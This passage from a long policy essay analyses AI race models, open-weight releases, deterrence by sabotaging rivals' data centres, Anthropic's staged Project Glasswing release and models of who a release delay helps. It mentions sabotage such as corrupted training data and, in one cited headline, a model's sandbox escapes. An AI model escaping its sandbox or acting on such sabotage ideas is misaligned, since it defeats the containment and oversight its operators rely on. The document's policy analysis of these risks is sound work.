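In that model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also matters. A higher score improves a state's odds of winning by an amount that depends on how "decisive" the race is. For example, a state whose score is 0.5 higher wins 62 per cent of the time at a decisiveness of 1, and more than 99 per cent of the time at 10.

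More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves the chance of winning. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but may abandon nearly all their precautions if they learn they are level. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are safer when both sides know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless the race is highly decisive.

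So far the AI race hasn't looked highly decisive, since followers match the leaders' earlier level within months and the leaders keep overtaking one another. An AI that could rapidly improve itself might change that. If governments come to believe a three-month lead will settle who dominates the century, publishing exactly how close the competitors are could frighten them into racing harder.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's behaviour still affects safety. The more it matters relative to the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes, because safety is then a public good that each side is tempted to leave to the other. An AI company that comes second still has a model, and can give everyone else access to it by publishing the weights, so a careful winner can't make such a race safe by itself.

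### What openness does to the lead and to the prize

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) explains how openness could reduce a leader's lead. If everybody can use the same algorithms and code, developers differ mainly in their chips and data, and more of them stay close to the frontier. If making a finished AI safe takes six more months, a developer with a year's lead can do the work and still come first, but one with a month's lead must choose between safety and winning. A safety measure that makes the AI much slower creates the same choice. If enough developers are close behind, Bostrom expects at least one to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

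Six months is about as long as the frontier lag in 2026. But that lag is how far the best open-weight model trails the leader, and the leader's nearest rival may be another closed company. In July, Kimi K3 ranked fourth on one index, behind three models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Banning open weights would not have given either company a longer lead over the other.

Bostrom also points out that openness can reduce the prize for winning. Developers who expect to share fully in the benefits of a rival's AI have less reason to put speed before safety. This corresponds to lower enmity in the model, and it could cancel out the effect of a smaller lead. When everyone knows everyone's capability and μ is no larger than enmity, the risk of disaster is:

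1 − μ ÷ (enmity × (number of teams + 1))

With two teams and both μ and enmity at 1, the risk is 67 per cent. If openness halves μ by making the teams more alike, the risk rises to 83 per cent. If it also halves enmity, the risk returns to 67 per cent. If it then brings in three more teams, the risk rises to 83 per cent again. Openness makes this race safer only if it reduces enmity enough to outweigh the effects of smaller leads and additional competitors.

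Publishing weights probably doesn't reduce the disadvantage of losing a race enough to slow it. It shares what the winner has already built, but not the winner's chips, customers or next model. The promise to share must also be binding. Bostrom notes that a developer gives up least by being open early on, when its ideas would have spread anyway, so it might sensibly start open and close later. But if rivals expect it to close at the critical moment, its earlier openness gives them little reason to slow down. Alibaba switched to closed flagship models and back within a year, which shows how easily such policies change.

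Bostrom uses "openness" mainly to mean publishing code and research. He tentatively concludes that this may well increase existential risk overall, and that an important drawback is that the leader loses the option to pause. He thinks openness about safety methods is good in nearly all circumstances. Releasing model weights gives rivals a finished capability but not the method for making it, so it may do less to help them build the next model than publishing code and research would, although distillation makes up some of the difference.

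### When catching up makes a race safer

A large lead doesn't guarantee caution either, because the trailing state may take more risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chances of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both.

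If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard waits. Helping it catch up is then dangerous, because it creates a second state willing to deploy. But if the states are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it may gamble on a technology it doesn't understand, because that is its only chance of winning. In that case, the shared risk falls once it catches up.

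This means that keeping a government's best models from a rival works best when the rival is far behind or not very hostile. If the rival is a bitter enemy a few months behind, restriction may provoke the recklessness it was supposed to prevent. But nobody can measure enmity, and governments tend to consider restrictions when it is already high.

Better safety techniques can also increase the total risk in this model. If engineers make a powerful version somewhat safer, states that would have held it back may decide to use it. Further improvements reduce the risk once the technology is safe enough.

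### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People often describe AI races as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. In another game, the stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but anyone can leave and catch a hare alone. Each hunter does best by staying as long as the others stay too.

A race can be either game, depending on how dangerous it is to cut corners. Suppose two equally capable developers each choose whether to be careful. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one cuts corners, it always wins. The winner sometimes causes a disaster, but only if it cut corners. The table uses the payoffs from *Racing to the Precipice*, with an enmity of 1.

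| Choices | Payoffs if cutting corners carries a 20% risk of disaster | Payoffs if it carries a 60% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| One cuts corners | 0.8 for that one, 0 for the other | 0.4 for that one, 0 for the other |
| Both cut corners | 0.4 each | 0.2 each |

When cutting corners carries a 20 per cent risk, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. A developer gains by cutting corners whether its rival is careful (0.8 instead of 0.5) or reckless (0.4 instead of 0). At 60 per cent, the race is a stag hunt, because a developer with a careful rival does better by being careful too. With these payoffs, the race is a stag hunt whenever the risk is more than half the enmity, so at an enmity of 0.5, a risk of just over 25 per cent is enough.

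The right policy depends on which game the developers are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, they have no reason to keep a promise to be careful unless there is a penalty for breaking it. In a stag hunt, each will be careful if it is confident enough that the other will be. At a 60 per cent risk, being careful is the better choice if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful too, so inspections might be enough even without penalties.

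Developers act on their own estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. Two companies that put the risk at 20 per cent will act as if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the true figure is 60 per cent. Convincing evidence of danger could therefore make them more willing to cooperate, even before any government passes a law.

Openness lowers enmity between rivals if it shares the benefits of AI. That makes the race more likely to be a stag hunt, in which each rival prefers to be careful as long as the others are. But openness also adds rivals, and the more there are, the less likely it is that all of them will be careful. If ten rivals each have an independent 95 per cent chance of being careful, the chance that all ten are is only about 60 per cent. The number of rivals who matter is probably well below the number of people who can download a model, because most of those people don't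 have the chips to compete at the frontier.

### Sabotage for rivals, non-proliferation for everyone else

Hostile states may not trust each other enough to cooperate as in a stag hunt. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that such states rely on threats instead. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They worry that a state might try to gain lasting dominance with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. That state's rivals would be in danger if it succeeded or if it lost control of the AI.

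Hendrycks and colleagues expect those rivals to wreck the project before it finishes. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The attacks would escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, and finally to missiles. Burying a data centre would take years and wouldn't protect it from insiders or hackers. They argue that the superpowers are already in this situation and should make it more stable. They recommend agreeing on what each kind of attack means, building data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections so that nobody attacks a centre that only runs consumer services.

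These threats won't stop terrorists, so the second part of the strategy is non-proliferation. Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium, companies would protect their models' weights from theft, and providers would check who uses dangerous capabilities. States would also agree not to publish the weights of models as capable as expert virologists. The strategy still allows some open models. Hendrycks and colleagues would let technologies spread widely if they favour defence, limit those that favour attack and could cause a catastrophe, and treat cases in between as debatable. The third part, competitiveness, includes making AI chips at home and adopting AI in the armed forces.

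One weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that states can't easily tell which AI projects to threaten, because a training run for a dangerous AI may look much like one for the next commercial model. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium partly because states couldn't verify it, yet the standoff they describe also depends on knowing what rivals are building. A state can attack on less evidence than a treaty needs, but it will then make more mistakes.

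Secrecy also weakens sabotage as a deterrent. Proponents count it as an advantage that training runs often go wrong anyway, so a covert attack can pass for a bug. But an attack deters no one if the victim never notices it, and an attack obvious enough to deter risks retaliation between nuclear powers. Sabotage may also only delay a rival. The proponents' main precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran went on enriching uranium afterwards.

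Still, states can sabotage each other's data centres whether or not anyone adopts sabotage as a strategy. A government that plans to rush to build superintelligence in secret has to consider how its rivals will respond, and agreed limits on that response would be better than none.

### If a state lets its companies publish

Deterrence and non-proliferation are fairly compatible while every powerful model stays on guarded servers, because states watch each other's projects and terrorists can't get the models. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that superpowers will steal models from each other. They think shutting out every foreign spy would take years and drive away much of the workforce, so they want security good enough to stop terrorists and disloyal insiders. A government that stole a model would usually keep it secret.

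Publishing model weights does the most damage to non-proliferation, yet it may not trigger the threat of sabotage that deterrence relies on. Sabotage has to come before publication, because afterwards there are too many copies to destroy. But publishing a model is nearly the opposite of seeking a monopoly, and a superpower has little reason to attack a data centre over a model that it will soon be able to download.

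Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to support the proposed agreement on virology models out of self-interest, as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to keep nuclear materials from others. The comparison works best for pandemics, since a virus released anywhere could reach the country that published the model. It works less well for cyberattacks, because a government may believe that its rivals have more to lose. Unlike sharing enriched uranium, publishing a model also helps a country that is behind in AI take customers from the leader and makes a foreign monopoly less likely, while the harm from misuse is spread across the whole world.

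States would also have to agree on when a model counts as an expert virologist. Some closed models already score far above experts on written virology questions, but novices with similar help did poorly in the laboratory. A limit based on written tests would apply to many more models than one based on practical help with a weapon. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds large differences in safety practices between developers and between countries, and no commonly adopted standards for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. States would need to agree on a common test and run it before a model is published.

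### The case against restriction

Restriction gives a great deal of power to whoever keeps access. If AI can do most valuable work, a company that controls the best model can choose which firms prosper, and a government that controls it can monitor its citizens and depend less on their cooperation. Elections, strikes and competition restrain the powerful partly because the powerful need other people. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that AI-driven surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable. A policy that prevented a terrorist attack but led to such a regime would do much more harm than good.

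The people who decide what is too dangerous may also benefit from the decision. CSET quotes one advocate of openness who says that some large companies lobby for licences to avoid competing with open-source models. Another, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, expects proprietary systems to control everybody's "digital diet" soon, and considers this a much greater danger than any imagined catastrophe from misuse of open systems. Closed development also leaves fewer people to notice mistakes. Bostrom points out that developers can deceive themselves more easily about their AI's safety than about its abilities, because they get much less feedback on safety.

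Shutting people out doesn't make them give up, either. They expect the winner to keep the benefits, which makes losing worse and so increases the enmity in the model. A state without access has strong reasons to build its own chips, steal the weights or deploy something it barely understands. Secrecy makes this worse if it leads people to overestimate their rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, which the United States pursued partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

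These arguments weigh strongly against letting a few companies or officials decide in private, but they give less support to publishing every model, because published weights leave much of the power where it was. Bostrom notes that when everybody has the same algorithms, influence depends more on who owns the computing power, which follows existing wealth. A citizen who downloads a model gains some independence from its maker but still doesn't own a data centre. Hosted access at ordinary prices also spreads many of the economic benefits, although the provider can withdraw it.

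Some abilities, such as making a pandemic virus, become more dangerous as more people acquire them. This supports restricting a small set of capabilities, with outside checks on whoever keeps them, but it doesn't justify withholding the best general models from the public.

### What pacing development would change

According to the news agency ANI, Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it.

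Evaluators inside the companies could give each company the confidence in its rivals that cooperation in a stag hunt requires. But the race models suggest that evaluators should be careful about what they publish, because in *Racing to the Precipice* information about capability makes the race more dangerous. An evaluator who confirms that a company is following its safety plan, without revealing how advanced its AI is, could reassure rivals and give them less reason to rush. Keeping new capabilities secret would, however, leave the public less able to prepare for them.

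Closing open weights would still leave the leading closed companies in a close race with each other. Coordination on pace would address this problem, because if they all stopped for the same six months of safety work, none would lose its place to another.

However, leading developers that pause could lose their lead over everybody else. If open-weight developers are six months behind and keep moving at their old pace, they would catch up during a six-month pause, and the leaders' next advance would start from capabilities that anyone could download. Defenders would get more time before the next dangerous capability existed, but the adaptation buffer after it appeared might be much shorter. In practice, the followers would probably slow down as they approached the frontier, since they would have fewer new ideas and answers to copy.

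A longer pause would therefore also have to include the followers, among them Chinese companies. The followers might reasonably suspect the leaders of protecting their own position, because a cartel would also want its members to agree on how fast to improve their products. Bostrom suggests that rivals own shares in one another and set up joint research ventures, so that each gains if another succeeds. Such arrangements would be politically difficult between American and Chinese companies, but unlike a pause alone, they would reduce the enmity that makes the race dangerous.

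## Staged release and what a delay buys

In a staged release, the developer gives a new model to selected users first and to wider groups later. Unlike a pause, which delays everyone, this can let people who would use the model for defence start before others get access. If the first users maintain important software or protect hospitals, they may finish some defensive work before attackers get a comparable capability. Whether they do depends on how fast they work and how soon attackers find another way to get that capability.

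### From GPT-2 to Mythos Preview

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published a small version first and larger ones over the following months. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that OpenAI released the weights of the largest version 264 days after the announcement. The delay gave researchers time to study misuse, but there was no specific flaw to repair.

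In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a staged release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at turning software flaws into working attacks. Early users were to use it to find and fix such flaws in important software. Anthropic expected comparable abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who wouldn't handle them safely. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the roughly 50 first partners. Anthropic delayed public release because it thought no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

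### What the first users found and fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many other companies, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

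Repairs went more slowly in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that 1,587 were real, though they rated only 1,094 as high or critical. By then Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

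Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. Others were overloaded, and a few asked the company to slow down.

The share of reported flaws with a fix has risen, but most still have none. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published in June, counted 97 fixes for 1,596 reported flaws, or 6 per cent. On 2 November Anthropic (2026) listed 629 fixes for 5,087 flaws, or 12 per cent.

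Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, gets a much lower number from Anthropic's ledger, a public register of individual findings. In November he found 217 marked as fixed, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). He had counted 202 in September, only 15 fewer, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). The ledger covers almost exactly as many reported flaws as Anthropic's headline count, so missing entries can't explain the difference. Perhaps Anthropic is slower to mark a flaw as fixed in the ledger.

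Poireault compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 of the project's findings, which gives about 0.6 per cent. This is too harsh, because outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them and maintainers can't patch a flaw that nobody has reported to them. A fairer estimate is 4 to 12 per cent of the flaws reported to maintainers. These counts cover Anthropic's scans of open-source software and leave out what partners fixed in their own code.

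Outsiders can't tell how much that was. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem and denies that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do. Anthropic concedes that many public models can already find large numbers of flaws, though it says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting them. If so, keeping Mythos Preview private mainly delayed attackers' ability to exploit difficult flaws and did little to stop them from finding ordinary ones.

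Anthropic has also passed some of the checking to maintainers. By October it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. The total later fell to 3,225 because many reports were duplicates, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports through Glasswing. He analysed 34 and concluded that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity.

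Companies fix their own code much faster. In three weeks, business customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities using Claude Security, which runs on the weaker Opus 4.7. That is more than three times the 629 open-source patches that followed seven months of Glasswing. The comparison is loose, since nobody has published how serious the 2,100 were, but it suggests that code owners using a good model can do more for defence than outsiders who use a better one and have to send the owners reports.

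A patch also protects only the people who install it. In TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*, Jim Reavis of the Cloud Security Alliance warns that a patch gives attackers "a complete blueprint" for an exploit. Organisations that update slowly may therefore be in more danger after a flood of patches than before it. The Alliance had warned in April that current patching routines weren't built for so many new flaws, according to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026).

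### Who was left out

Most of Glasswing's first partners were large American companies. Ee and Kraprayoon had proposed a small coalition of this kind a year earlier, because a few firms make the software that everybody else depends on. But their paper *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) points out that hospitals, utilities and port authorities also need help. They run critical systems, spend too little on security and can't outbid banks for skilled staff. These organisations have been fairly safe until now because human attackers were scarce.

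Access to a powerful model alone wouldn't help a water company much. Ee and Kraprayoon think governments should first decide which defenders matter most, then pay for tools that work for those defenders and send engineers to install them. They suggest testing the tools on digital copies of the control systems before connecting the tools to a real plant. ARPA-H, an American health research agency, is already spending more than $40 million on automated patching tools for hospitals.

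Ee and Kraprayoon compare a wasted head start to China's experience with Covid-19. China kept the virus out for about two years, but its vaccines were less potent than Western ones and too few vulnerable elderly people took them. When it lifted its restrictions, a wave of deaths followed.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the group would grow by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. It also estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. No company can vet that many one by one, so a defender-first window has to lead either to general release or to a lasting system of checks on users. Anthropic had said in late May that it intended to release Mythos in the coming weeks, and newer versions followed, including one in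 November (Kovacs, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, 2026).

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability appears in frontier models and when it spreads. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

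Toner's argument depends on the difference between watching the most advanced AI and keeping a given ability, such as hacking a power grid, from terrorists. A government can do the first by concentrating on a few companies with enormous computing clusters, even as the frontier moves. The second gets harder every year because the cost of reproducing the ability keeps falling. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by guarding enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium.

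She therefore rejects the permanent non-proliferation that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose against terrorists, though she accepts much of what they would do in the short term. She supports a delay between private frontier models and open equivalents, and suspects that many advocates of non-proliferation also want only a delay of a year or two. The key difference is that a delay can end safely if society has become harder to hurt, whereas a permanent restriction has to keep working.

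Defenders get a longer buffer if developers postpone wide release, or if researchers forecast a capability earlier so that preparation begins before the model exists. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, which would give defenders a buffer of 8 to 14 months counting from April. A good forecast six months before Mythos Preview would have added almost as much time as the lower estimate, without keeping the model from anyone.

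For biology, Toner thought the buffer had already begun, because companies could see that their models would soon help novices make known pathogens. She suggested better screening of DNA orders, stockpiles of protective equipment, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and early detection of outbreaks. The American government has probably wasted some of this buffer by delaying updates to its DNA screening rules.

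Toner doesn't claim that the strategy will work. If AI advances very fast, several dangers could arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. Somebody might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. She is less hopeful about using adaptation against AI that escapes human control, because societies have long experience with dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than people.

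### Avoiding, defending and remedying

A longer buffer helps only people who know how to use it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has it. The paper describes harm as happening in five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Staged release acts on the second step, while adaptation acts on the last three by avoiding dangerous use, defending against the initial harm and remedying its effects.

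A terrorist group might want to use AI to shut down a power grid. Governments can make an attempt less likely by agreeing to find and prosecute attackers across borders. If the group tries anyway, patched software and shared warnings can keep it out. If it gets in, backup generators can keep hospitals open, and engineers who have practised restarting the grid can restore power sooner. The generators would work just as well after an attack nobody had foreseen.

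Bernardi and colleagues also describe a cycle for doing this, in which a society assesses the risks, chooses its responses, carries them out, and measures whether they worked. By this standard, Project Glasswing has been strong at finding dangers and much weaker at carrying out repairs. Its public counts are still useful because they show where the work is stuck.

Societies have adapted to dangerous technology before. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a companion post, notes that seatbelts, crumple zones, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving caused road deaths to fall from around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept growing. But cars had been common for decades by then. Bernardi and colleagues also note that governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were well known, whereas the frontier lag is a matter of months.

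### Countries that can't use the buffer

Poorer countries may get little from the buffer. Adaptation depends on skilled security staff, working hospitals, clean water, reliable supplies and officials who can act on a warning. If an attack took down the grid, repairs could take far longer in a country with few electrical engineers than in a rich one. A developer that waits until American banks and hospitals are ready may therefore still release its model before poorer countries are prepared.

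Some defences are easy to share between countries. A software patch written in California works just as well in Kinshasa if someone there installs it. A disease surveillance system is harder to share because it needs laboratories, trained people and money every year. Poorer countries could buy finished protection from abroad, but they would then depend on foreign companies for essential services. Countries with few computer-controlled services have less for hackers to attack, but that doesn't protect their people from a pandemic.

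This objection is right that resilience in rich countries doesn't justify a careless release. But developers shouldn't have to withhold a model until every country is ready, because building a health system can take decades and nobody expects to keep a capability scarce for that long. Restriction also hurts defenders in poorer countries, who have less money for alternatives. A better conclusion is that rich countries and AI companies should pay for some of the preparation abroad while they still have time. Detecting outbreaks faster there would protect the donors too.

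### Whom does restriction delay?

Restricting a model delays defenders as well as attackers. Commey's preprint uses a mathematical model to compare the two delays. The model has three groups:

- Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a model, distil it or use a foreign one.
- Opportunistic adversaries have few resources and misuse whatever is easy to get.
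- Defenders are the many separate organisations and software maintainers who protect systems, often with little money.

The developer chooses among controlled access, a defender-first window followed by public release, open weights with default safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. If it restricts the model, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute. Commey describes each wait by a yearly rate, and the average wait in years is 1 divided by that rate. With illustrative, unmeasured rates of 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, adversaries wait an average of 1.05 years and defenders 1.43 years.

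Commey then adds up how long each group has the capability, giving later years less weight. With a discount rate *r*, a group that finds substitutes at rate *s* has this much access:

*s* ÷ (*r* × (*s* + *r*))

At Commey's discount rate of 0.35, having the model from the first day onwards is worth 2.86 years. Restriction reduces that to 2.09 years for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders, so defenders lose more.

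The formula always rises with *s*, because a group that finds a substitute sooner has more time left to use it. Restriction therefore gives more access time to whichever side, adversaries or defenders, finds substitutes faster. If their rates are equal, neither side gains an advantage.

This still doesn't show that release is better. In the example, restriction takes away about 0.8 years of the adversaries' access, which may matter a great deal. Amateurs also have almost no substitutes, so release gives them nearly the whole capability. After one year of restriction, the chance that a group still has no substitute is 39 per cent for sophisticated adversaries, 50 per cent for defenders and close to 100 per cent for amateurs. These percentages are also the shares of the capability's value that release would add for each group at that date.

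How useful the model is to each side also matters. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries as to defenders. After a year, release adds slightly more to the adversaries' capability than to the defenders'. Restriction does nothing to weaken a hostile state that already has an equally good model, but it can still be worthwhile if it stops enough amateurs.

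### The odds of a useful window

A defender-first window works in Commey's model only if the selected defenders deploy their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. The chance of this is:

P = *m* ÷ (*m* + *a*) × (1 − exp(−(*m* + *a*) × *T*))

Here *m* is the defenders' deployment rate, *a* is the adversaries' substitution rate and *T* is the length of the window in years. The fraction is the chance that the defenders finish first given unlimited time. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

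In Commey's example of a nearly useless window, *m* is 0.5 and *a* is 4, so on average defenders need two years to deploy and adversaries need three months to find a substitute. A one-year window succeeds with probability 0.111 × 0.989, or about 0.11, and an unlimited window would do hardly any better.

Commey's baseline rates are more favourable, with *m* at 2.5 and *a* at 0.95. At these rates, a four-month window has a success probability of 0.725 × 0.683, or about 0.50. The table shows what happens if the developer extends the window or the defenders work faster.

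| Defenders' average time to deploy | Adversaries' average time to substitute | Window | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 months | 1 year | 11% |
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 4 months | 50% |
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 8 months | 65% |
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | Unlimited | 72% |
| 2.4 months | 12.6 months | 4 months | 72% |

Doubling the defenders' speed helps as much as extending the four-month window indefinitely. A developer that wants the delay to work might therefore do better to pay for engineers than to withhold the model longer, and the public would also get access sooner.

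Anthropic's figures support very different estimates of how fast Glasswing's defenders work. Anthropic says a serious bug takes two weeks to patch on average, which would make *m* about 26. But if maintainers patched only 12 per cent of reported flaws in seven months, *m* would be about 0.23. With *a* at 0.95, a seven-month window would succeed 96 per cent of the time at the higher rate and 10 per cent at the lower. The two-week average presumably leaves out bugs nobody has patched, while the 12 per cent includes many that Anthropic reported only recently. Since most reported flaws remain unpatched, the lower estimate is probably closer for open-source software. Neither estimate includes the time users take to install a patch.

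### Which policy comes out best?

Commey ranks the four policies by adding up the benefits of access, then subtracting the harm from attacks and a one-time penalty for irreversible losses. In the model, harm grows more than proportionally with attackers' lead over defenders. The model assumes that sophisticated adversaries can strip default safeguards from open weights, but that the safeguards deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse and make defensive work 13 per cent less effective.

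Commey calculated the results for one set of baseline values, then for 2,048 combinations spread evenly over chosen ranges of thirteen inputs. The welfare figures have meaning only relative to each other.

| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with default safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window, then public release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
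| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

In the model's baseline case, the defender-first window narrowly beats immediate release with safeguards. The best window lasts 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation, partly because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

Each percentage in the last column is the share of combinations in which a policy came out best, not the probability that it is the best policy. Safeguarded weights came out best in 43.6 per cent of combinations, but the chance that they are the best policy depends on how likely each combination is. Commey chose the ranges to illustrate different mechanisms and counted every combination equally, including ones that may be far from reality. The shares also change with the ranges, even though the facts about the world stay the same.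 Wider ranges raise controlled access from 18.3 to 32.3 per cent, and narrower ones reduce it to 7.7 per cent.

How the result varies with the assumptions is more informative. Controlled access is best in only 2.5 per cent of combinations when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, but in 38.2 per cent when it is in the highest. That share falls from 25.3 to 12.9 per cent as adversaries go from the slowest quarter to the fastest, and from 31.5 to 6.5 per cent as the benefits of wider access grow. People who agree about how fast attackers find substitutes may therefore still disagree about release, because they value access differently or expect different numbers of amateurs to misuse it.

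### Testing the assumptions

Commey treats the two groups' waits as independent, but a single public release can end both. When Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, adversaries and defenders could download them on the same day. With independent waits at the baseline rates, adversaries get a substitute first 58 per cent of the time. If defenders instead get substitutes only from public releases, which adversaries get too, and adversaries also have a private route to substitutes with a rate of 0.25, the average waits stay the same. But adversaries then get one first only 26 per cent of the time, and both groups get it together 74 per cent of the time.

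The result about access time still holds with this change because it depends only on how long each group waits, but the policies may rank differently. In the model, restriction does the most harm while attackers have a capability that defenders lack, and shared releases make such periods rarer. By assuming independence, Commey probably makes restriction look somewhat worse than it is.

Protecting some users may speed up attacks on others, because attackers can learn about the flaws from defenders' patches, as Reavis warned. The window formula assumes the two are independent. It also leaves out leaks from the selected users. Project Glasswing has grown to about 200 organisations, and a leak from any of them could end the window early.

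The constant rates are unrealistic too. They make an adversary that lacks a substitute as likely to find one in the first week as in any later week, although rivals normally need months to catch up. If adversaries always took exactly 1.05 years, a four-month window would succeed 57 per cent of the time instead of 50, and a one-year window 92 per cent instead of 70. Windows shorter than the frontier lag may therefore work better than the formula implies. Defenders don't work at a constant rate either. They tend to fix the easy cases first and may never reach some old equipment, so the last months of a long window could achieve very little.

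Commey also treats access as all or nothing, though a substitute is often good enough for one job and useless for another. Kimi K3, which did poorly at browser exploits, can substitute for only some of Mythos Preview's abilities, so a single substitution rate can't describe the delay. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for K3, which a criminal organisation may find easier to afford than a small hospital. When Commey extends the baseline to include delays between release and effective use, immediate release with safeguards beats the defender-first window only if defenders put the model to effective use sooner than sophisticated adversaries do.

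The order of the benefits may matter even more. In all 2,048 combinations, Commey assumes that society benefits more from wider access under every open policy than under control, and calls this the model's most consequential structural assumption. Someone who thinks hosted access already provides nearly all the benefits has much less reason to trust the high share for safeguarded weights.

Commey recommends ending a window when specific work is finished, such as testing patches and protecting systems, rather than on a set date. That is sensible, since a date can pass without anyone being safer. But a developer that waits for every repair could still be withholding its model long after attackers have downloaded an equivalent. Commey therefore also recommends that the developer review its decision whenever comparable foreign weights appear, the cost of using such models falls sharply or the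 promised repairs don't happen.

Defenses are harder to finish during a delay in biology, because new vaccines and cleaner indoor air take years and a delay is likely to last months. Even a short delay could be long enough for DNA suppliers to start screening every order, if governments had the rules ready when it began.

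## Screening the users of hosted models

When a staged release ends, the company may have far too many customers to choose each one by hand. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can use screened access, which lets everyone use the model but reserves some abilities for people the company has checked. The company has to judge from documents and typed messages whether someone is a security engineer or a criminal, and it will sometimes get this wrong.

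### Structured access

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) described the idea when most of the debate was about which code and models researchers should publish. He pointed out that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use. A company can let people use the model without letting them copy it.

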